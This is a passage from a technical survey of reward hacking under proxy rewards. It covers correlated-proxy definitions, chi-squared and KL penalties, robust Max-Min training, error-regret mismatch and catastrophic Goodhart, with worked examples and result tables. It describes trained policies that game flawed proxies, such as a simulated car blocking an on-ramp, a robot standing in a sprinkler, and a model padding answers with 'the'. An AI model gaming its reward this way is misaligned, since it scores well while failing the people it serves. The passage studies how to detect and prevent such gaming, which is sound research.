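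The reference reward may also be a poor target. On two tasks from a third collection, HumanoidBench, the BIRD researchers found that a simulated humanoid could earn a high reference reward for walking or crawling without doing either normally. Nine of 67 learned policies got more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters, two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable rewards. If a reference reward can be hacked, a small distance from it doesn't show that a learned reward is good. The EPIC distances came from other tasks, so it is only a conjecture that this problem affects them. A milder version certainly applies to MuJoCo, where the reference reward for some tasks penalizes effort but the benchmark score measures only the distance covered.

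No experiment in the paper separates these explanations. The result is evidence against using EPIC to choose among several reasonable candidate rewards. It does not contradict EPIC's theorem, which concerns optimal policies and provides little information at distances of 0.2 or more.

### What carries over to single responses

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the episode ends after a single step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in episodes of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero, or shaping can change which policy is best. If each finished response could have its own potential, shaping could add any number to any response's reward and reverse any ranking.

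With final potentials at zero, the shaping term shrinks to $-\Phi(x)$, a constant for each prompt $x$. This is the same constant that preference comparisons leave undetermined, and that an inferred reward cannot recover either. All the machinery for removing shaping then reduces to subtracting each prompt's average:

$$c(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[r(x,y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is a response drawn from some fixed policy, such as the reference policy. This is what VAL gives when the episode ends after one action. There are no dynamics left to model and no impossible transitions to avoid, so most of the dispute between EPIC, DARD and STARC falls away.

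The subtraction itself is worth keeping. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have true rewards of 5 and 6, and two responses to a hard prompt have 0 and 1. A learned reward gives 6 and 5 to the easy prompt's responses, and 1 and 0 to the hard prompt's. The correlation over all four responses is 0.92, because both rewards are higher on the easy prompt. After subtraction it is −1, which is correct, since the learned reward scores the worse response higher on both prompts. Gleave and colleagues proved more generally that if episodes start in different states, shaping can bring the correlation between any two rewards' episode returns arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Here, the prompts are the starting states.

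Invariance to scale is less suitable when training uses a KL penalty. Two rewards at distance 0 can then produce quite different models if their scales differ, unless the developer also adjusts the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

The true reward is also rarely available for comparison. EPIC helps a little because, as a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality. If a carefully built stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true one. This bound still requires separate evidence that the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward.

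Coverage remains the largest difficulty, and it is worse for single responses because the number of possible responses is astronomical. If the reference policy gives some response once in a million tries and the trained policy gives it half the time, the factor $K$ in EPIC's bound is at least 500,000 for a sample drawn from the reference policy. STARC's upper bound avoids $K$ only because its distance covers every possible response, including those that no sample contains.

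## Correlated proxies: why high correlation can hide an exploitable error

A sample from the reference policy can include responses that exploit a flaw in the proxy reward, but so few that they barely affect the correlation. Suppose that 99.9% of a model's responses have a proxy reward equal to their true reward, and that these rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The other 0.1% exploit the flaw. Their true reward is −3, lower than that of almost any ordinary response, but their proxy reward is 5, higher than that of almost any ordinary response.

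### One flawed response in a thousand

On the reference policy's own responses, this proxy looks excellent. The product of the two rewards averages 1 for ordinary responses and is −15 for flawed ones. The variances are 1.008 for the true reward and 1.024 for the proxy, and both means are close enough to zero to ignore, so Pearson correlation is

$$\rho \approx \frac{0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-15)}{\sqrt{1.008 \times 1.024}} \approx 0.97.$$

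When ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus six times the mean squared difference in rank. The flawed responses, 0.1% of the total, move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, a difference of about 1, while the others hardly move. The mean squared difference is therefore about 0.001, and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 0.001, or about 0.99.

Pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%, because only 0.2% of pairs (2 × 0.001 × 0.999) contain one flawed and one ordinary response, and the proxy misorders almost all of these. Top-10% agreement is 99%, because the flawed responses take up 0.1 of the 10 percentage points. Top-0.1% agreement is close to zero, because the flawed responses fill the whole top 0.1% by proxy reward. An ordinary response scores above 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws.

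Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever the n draws include one. The chance that they include none is $0.999^n$, and the choice is then the best of n ordinary responses, whose average reward we can call $m_n$. The expected true reward is therefore

$$0.999^n\, m_n - 3\,(1 - 0.999^n).$$

| n | Chance of a flawed response | $m_n$ | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
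| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 4.4 | −0.7 |

At n = 1,000, for example, the expected true reward is 0.368 × 3.24 − 3 × 0.632 ≈ −0.7. The true reward peaks at around 70 draws. Beyond roughly 700 draws, best-of-n gives a lower true reward than taking the first response, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Of the four statistics, only top-k agreement can reveal the problem, and only if its cut-off matches the amount of selection. Best-of-n picks from roughly the top 1/n of responses, so agreement on the top 10% (the cut-off Beigi and colleagues use for reconstructed rewards) is informative about best-of-10 but not about best-of-1,000.

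Pearson correlation can also change without a matching change in how exploitable the proxy is. If the proxy scored the flawed responses at 50 instead of 5, the correlation would drop to 0.45, but best-of-1,000 would choose almost exactly the same responses. If the score stayed at 5 but the flaw occurred only once in 100,000 responses, the correlation would rise to 0.9997. Best-of-1,000 would then seldom find the flaw, but reinforcement learning might, and a policy that always produced flawed responses would still have a proxy return of 5 and a true return of −3.

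These values are exact for the whole distribution. A sample of 1,000 labelled responses has a 37% chance of containing no flawed response, and every statistic estimated from such a sample would be perfect.

### Hacking as a fall below the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking around this pattern. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

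$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R).$$

The correlation requirement rules out rewards that were never sensible proxies. Optimising the negated true reward also lowers the true return, but nobody would call that reward hacking. The comparison with the reference policy supplies a threshold for deciding whether a policy with mediocre results has hacked its proxy or just failed to become very good.

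One example is a traffic simulator with a few automated cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed. When the automated cars drive much as people do, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But when reinforcement learning optimises the proxy, an automated car stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Traffic on the highway then flows freely and average speed rises, but the cars on the ramp never arrive.

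The definition also covers learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$ times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. In the opening example, the error is 8 on one response in a thousand, so the mean squared error is 0.064, or 6% of the variance, and the guaranteed correlation is 0.94. A learned reward with low average error is therefore a correlated proxy, but it can still be exploited.

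By this definition, best-of-1,000 in the example is reward hacking and best-of-100 is not. Nearly a tenth of best-of-100's responses use the trick, but the gains on the other responses outweigh the damage.

### How much a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much any policy $\pi$ gains in true reward, given its gain in proxy reward and its distance from the reference policy:

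$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}}{r}.$$

Each gain $G$ is the new policy's average reward per step minus the reference policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ gives the share of time a policy $\pi$ spends in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1$ under $\mu_\pi$, where $\pi$ is the new policy.

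To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and it has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to policy $\pi$ can change the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. This change equals the gain in proxy reward minus r times the gain in true reward, and rearranging gives the bound.

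For a policy that always uses the trick in the opening example, the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999. The proxy gain is 4.9 standard deviations and the penalty is $\sqrt{0.062 \times 999}$, or 7.9, so the bound allows a loss of (7.9 − 4.9)/0.97, or about 3.0. This is almost exactly the real loss. For best-of-n, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.2 at n = 16, where the real gain is 1.7, and at least 1.0 at n = 100, where it is 2.0. At n = 1,000 the bound allows a loss of up to 1.1, and the real loss is 0.7. If a developer somehow knew that the correlation was exactly 0.97, the bound would show that best-of-100 is safe and that best-of-1,000 might not be.

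For a given $\chi^2$, a weaker correlation lowers the largest possible value of the right-hand side, despite the factor 1/r, because the penalty also grows. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. That factor is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.78 for a correlation of 0.97.

The bound has two practical limits. It gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the reference policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite. It also may not guarantee any improvement. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy.

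### Why chi-squared, and why on the behaviour visited

The usual penalty in language-model training is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The bound uses a different divergence and applies it to something other than action probabilities.

Chi-squared divergence is relevant because a correlation limits only the variance of the proxy's error. Suppose the error is 1,000 on a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and zero on all others, so that its variance is about 1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has an average error of 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is 100, the square root of which equals the average error. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The KL penalty on a response grows linearly with the logarithm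 of this ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

The argument for penalising differences in the states a policy visits, rather than in its action probabilities, comes from tasks with many steps. In a simulator of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The two policies have similar action probabilities, but the small differences in dose accumulate until the patient's typical glucose level is far outside the healthy range.

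Their proof uses an even simpler case. An agent in a good state has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step under the reference policy and a 2% chance under the new one. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004, yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's discounted time in the good state falls by a third. If the proxy wrongly prefers the state the agent moves to, the proxy return rises and the true return falls. Laidlaw and colleagues generalize this case to prove that, for any correlation below 1, no penalty on action probabilities from the broad family that includes KL and chi-squared can rule out such a failure in every environment.

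If a chatbot's whole response counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are identical. If each token is a separate action, the KL versions are still identical, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The choice for chatbots is therefore just between KL and chi-squared. An agent that uses tools gets results it can't fully predict, so the two kinds of penalty are no longer equivalent.

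### Results in five environments

To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They call the method ORPO, for occupancy-regularized policy optimization, and tested it in five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
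- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk and the proxy measures the cost of insulin.
- In the language-model task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

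In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty pushed the true reward far below the reference policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs with each method's best penalty coefficient.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, chi-squared on behaviour visited | Training on the true reward |
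|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The evidence for applying the penalty to what the policy visits is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared. In the glucose task, the usual KL penalty on actions prevents the collapse but brings no improvement, whereas the new penalty closes most of the gap to training on the true reward. Replacing chi-squared with KL in the new penalty gives −48.9, nearly as good as the −47.6 with chi-squared. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. Even that closes only about a fifth of the gap, because the penalty keeps the policy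 near a mediocre reference policy.

For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared is that it is easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five of nine coefficients, spanning a hundredfold range, while KL beat it at two. When GPT-4o mini compared responses from the trained and reference models, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The worst of the five KL runs won 11.9% of comparisons, but the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

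An important weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers chose each coefficient by its true reward, which a developer wouldn't know. The language-model result also depends on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers did not train a policy on this model because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

### The stricter definition

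The hackability test from Skalse et al. (2022) uses no reference policy, and a proxy fails if it reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies, however unlikely those policies are. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] passes if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, but fails if the robot can act at random. For example, cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9.

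Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, then at least one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically. In the second case, the result behind STARC implies that the proxy differs from the true reward only by scaling, shaping and redistribution among an action's outcomes.

The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. If two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best under the proxy, but only 40% of the way under the true reward. A half-and-half mixture of the best and worst policies lies at 50% under both, so it scores lower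 than the third policy under the proxy and higher under the true reward. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy lies at the same percentage under both rewards, in which case the two rankings are identical.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose actions based only on the current state. It still holds when the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. Unless those policies all behave alike, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks them differently.

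Language models sample their responses, so the theorem applies to them. A proxy that misscores one response in a billion is hackable in this sense, and so is a proxy that is wrong half the time, so the definition can't help a developer choose between them. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot would discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

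The strict definition is useful because it rules out relying on any imperfect reward under unlimited optimisation, so safety has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation. It can also serve as a test when there are only a few policies. For example, a company that will choose among ten finished models by proxy score can estimate each model's true return and look for pairs in which the model with the higher proxy score has the lower true return.

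Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for monitoring a training run because it requires a comparison with only one policy, which the developer already has. However, the result depends on how good that policy is, so the same trained model can count as reward hacking when compared with a strong reference policy but not with a weak one. Neither definition classifies single responses, as a detector must.

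### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. For each policy, they work out which of these rewards would be the worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under it. If $P$ is the proxy rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the objective is

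$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

This is the exact worst case, in standard deviations of the true reward, for policies that only do things the reference policy sometimes does. It is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The difference is small in the opening example, where the guaranteed gain for best-of-16 rises from 1.16 to 1.24.

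Among rewards with a given mean, variance and correlation with the proxy, the worst for a policy is the rescaled proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it is low where the policy has increased its visits most. For a policy that always uses the trick, this is exactly the true reward from the opening example, which equals the proxy minus 8 on flawed responses.

Liu and colleagues tested the method, which they call Max-Min, in the same five environments. The worst-case values are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

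| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

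Max-Min has a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, by a factor of more than 80,000 in the pandemic task. Under the true reward, it does better than ORPO in two environments and worse in three. Some loss is expected, since the method guards against rewards that may be quite unlike the true one.

The negative worst cases are more troubling. The reference policy scores exactly zero under the objective, because its proxy gain and divergence are both zero. A policy that maximised the objective therefore could not score below zero, but Max-Min does in all five environments. Training evidently did not find the maximum, and the results don't guarantee that any of these policies would beat its reference policy.

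Part of the difficulty is estimating $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too little. In the traffic task, its policy spent about 0.04% of its time on behaviour that the discriminator identified as absent from the reference policy. Training the discriminator longer halved this share, and Max-Min reduced it to zero. The true reward can be arbitrarily low on such behaviour, so the researchers excluded it from every method's worst-case values. They detected no such behaviour in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but say the discriminator may have missed it.

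The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained traffic policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, only values of 0.7 and above worked. They selected r by the worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward and so is more realistic than the selection method in the original ORPO experiments.

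They also suggest estimating r from a sample of labelled behaviour, computing a confidence interval, and using its lower end. This would fail badly for rare flaws. In the opening example, 37% of 1,000-response samples contain no flawed response, so the correlation estimated from them is exactly 1. The penalty is then zero, and training would optimise the proxy without restraint.

A variant of the method narrows the set of possible true rewards by assuming they are weighted sums of known features. In the traffic task, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. With this restriction, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 standard deviations for the traffic task and 0.65 for the pandemic task. When the researchers replaced the features with those of the true reward, such as commute time instead of speed, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee holds only if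 the designers have thought of the right features, and proxies are often flawed because the designers forgot one.

### Comparisons from the optimised policy

These penalties keep the trained policy close to the reference policy, so they help little when the reference policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address that case in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* by correcting the proxy. They train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and fit a correction to add to the proxy. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

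When the proxy misranks a pair, the data don't determine whether it scored the worse behaviour too high or the better one too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their training loss discourages changes to the score of the preferred behaviour, and to both scores when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. They gradually relax these restrictions in case the assumption is wrong. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method matched or beat approaches that learned a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies.

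The opening example suggests why so few comparisons can be enough. A pair of responses from the reference policy includes a flawed one 0.2% of the time, but this rises to 63% if one of the two comes from best-of-1,000 sampling.

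## Low test error with high regret

Developers usually check a learned reward by its average error on held-out test responses from the same source as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low average error guarantees a good policy. An error-regret mismatch occurs when the error is low but the policy trained on the reward has high regret. The main cause is that optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data. An error of size $D$ on behaviour with probability $p$ in the data adds only $p \times D$ to the average, but optimisation can raise the probability of that behaviour towards 1.

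### Two results that seem to conflict

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. They also prove that for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a learned reward function with that error to produce high regret. Both results can be true because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution, and no single level is low enough for every distribution.

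Both results are easy to see in a simple case with one prompt and a finite list of responses. Suppose every response has a probability of at least $m$ in the data, and the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$. Optimisation picks the response with the highest learned reward instead of the truly best one. For this to happen, the errors on these two responses must together be at least as large as the true reward lost. Each of the two has a probability of at least $m$, so $m$ times the sum of their errors is at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore

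$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely responses, an average error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The same guarantee would require an average error below $10^{-470}$, which no test could confirm.

For the opposite result, suppose the learned reward of a bad response is 10 too high. If the response has a probability of 0.001 in the data, this adds 0.01 to the average error. Any stricter limit on the error still allows the flaw if the response is rarer. Fluri and colleagues call such data unsafe, essentially meaning that the examples miss important scenarios.

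### What a penalty repairs

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the test data come from the reference policy and ordinary responses have true and learned rewards of 0. A flawed response has a true reward of −1 but a higher learned reward. The table shows three versions of this example with $\beta = 1$ and the same average error.

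| Learned reward of flawed response | Size of error | Share of reference responses | Average test error | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50% | 0.01 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.01 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.09% | 0.01 | 95% |

Each flawed response lowers the true reward by 1, so the regret equals the share of flawed responses in the last column. The penalty limits the effect of the small error but not of the large one, although the average test error is the same.

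Making the flaw rarer helps little. In the last row, the flawed response makes up more than half of the output once the penalty $\beta$ falls below 1.4. If that response were a thousand times rarer in the data, the threshold would be 0.72, so the developer could lower the penalty only by about half.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the general relation. Let $N$ be the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given response. At the same $\beta$, the best policies for the two rewards differ by the factor

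$$\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{N(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{true}}}\big[e^{N/\beta}\big]}.$$

If the proxy overrates one response by 2 and scores another correctly, the first becomes about 7 times too likely relative to the second at $\beta = 1$, 55 times at $\beta = 0.5$ and 3,000 times at $\beta = 0.25$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from a wrong proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. This describes the early growth well, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward. In the middle row of the table, the flawed response's share is 2% at $\beta = 2$, 20% at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.5$, so lowering $\beta$ further adds little to the loss.

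They also prove that a small enough error under the reference policy limits the damage at any fixed penalty. The difference in true return between the two policies is at most

$$C_\beta \times \mathrm{SD}(r^*) \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[N^2]}, \qquad C_\beta \le \frac{e^{2M/\beta}}{\beta},$$

where $\mathrm{SD}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy and $M$ is the largest absolute value of either reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit on $C_\beta$ is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$, 109 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 4.9 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. These are worst-case values, and the real loss may be far smaller. The paper's experiments compare how efficiently different training methods turn KL divergence into reward, so they don't test how fast the cost of a wrong proxy actually grows.

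The same bound applies to the common practice of averaging several reward models. Averaging $n$ models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does not remove errors they all share. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share some errors.

A different penalty can do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the chi-squared divergence, which also appeared in the bound for correlated proxies. For a learned reward $\hat r$, the best policy is then

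$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with the learned reward instead of exponentially. At $\beta = 1$, the flawed response ends up with a share of about 1% in all three rows of the table. In the last row, $\beta$ would have to fall to 0.009 before the policy gave only flawed responses.

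With a suitable $\beta$, Huang and colleagues show that the regret relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the reference policy. If $\pi^*$ always gives one excellent response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 then limits regret to about 0.1, times the constant. No method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. A KL penalty can miss the guarantee however the developer sets $\beta$.

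The guarantee depends on how often the reference policy gives good responses, not on how often it gives bad ones, because the penalty keeps rare bad responses from becoming common. But the penalty limits rare excellent responses just as much.

Best-of-n has no separate penalty, so n controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors in the learned reward. Huang and colleagues bound its regret by the sum of a term that shrinks as n grows and a term that grows with n, $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, and they construct cases in which regret does grow this way. Even with the best n, reducing $\varepsilon$ a thousandfold reduces the worst-case regret only about a hundredfold. On school mathematics problems, they found that the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of their chi-squared method didn't fall.

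### How large the largest errors are

In the table, the size of the largest error determined the damage, so the tail of the error distribution matters more than its average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask what a KL penalty achieves for different tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

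$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for a chatbot.

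Such a policy behaves like the reference policy except that it gives responses with a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $1/t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(X > t)}.$$

For $t = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.01 if the tail probability is $t^{-3}$, about 1 if it is $e^{-t}$, and about 500 for a standard normal distribution. As $t$ grows, the first value goes to zero, the second stays near 1 and the third grows without limit. Replacing $1/t$ with $c/t$ raises the gain to $c$, and the value for the $t^{-3}$ tail still goes to zero.

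If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is near zero has a similar average true reward. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but no more true reward than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The policy's true return need not fall below the reference policy's, so the policy may not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although its regret can be large. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

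They also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But almost all of the highest proxy rewards belong to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher proxy reward never raises the average true reward above 1.

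Limited evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normally distributed. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, though its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best ones 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because they were so improbable, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

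These tests measure the tail of the proxy reward, not of the error. They also can't rule out a flaw that the search missed because it occurs only once in a million responses. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that strong optimisation lowered the true reward, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike.

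Artificially adding heavy-tailed errors produced the predicted failure. Pythia 1B was trained on a reward model plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared, with the KL penalty adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target. The proxy reward exceeded a billion, and the model's answers filled up with "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, true reward rose steadily when the error was normally distributed. With most heavy-tailed errors, true reward began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws, even though the error had half the standard deviation of the true reward.

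*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports replacing the KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. It considers rewards whose tail probability falls roughly like $\exp(-t^\theta)$, with $\theta$ below 1 for heavy tails. It shows that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward a policy can reach, whereas limiting the KL divergence may not. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so this result agrees with the case for a chi-squared penalty. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that insert particular tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the stand-in for the true reward than KL did.

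### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

The results so far treat every error as a potential loss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on how training proceeds. They study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the current average. In their simplest setting, each response $y$ has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. The logit changes at the rate

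$$\pi(y)\,\big(r_P(y) - \bar r_P\big),$$

where $r_P$ is the proxy reward and $\bar r_P$ its current average. A high reward therefore has little effect on a response that the policy rarely gives.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The logit of the mediocre response rises 89 times as fast as that of the best one, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response. Learning then almost stops, because the average reward approaches 0.8 and nearly every sampled response has a reward close to that average. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy concentrates on the best response without first concentrating on the mediocre one.

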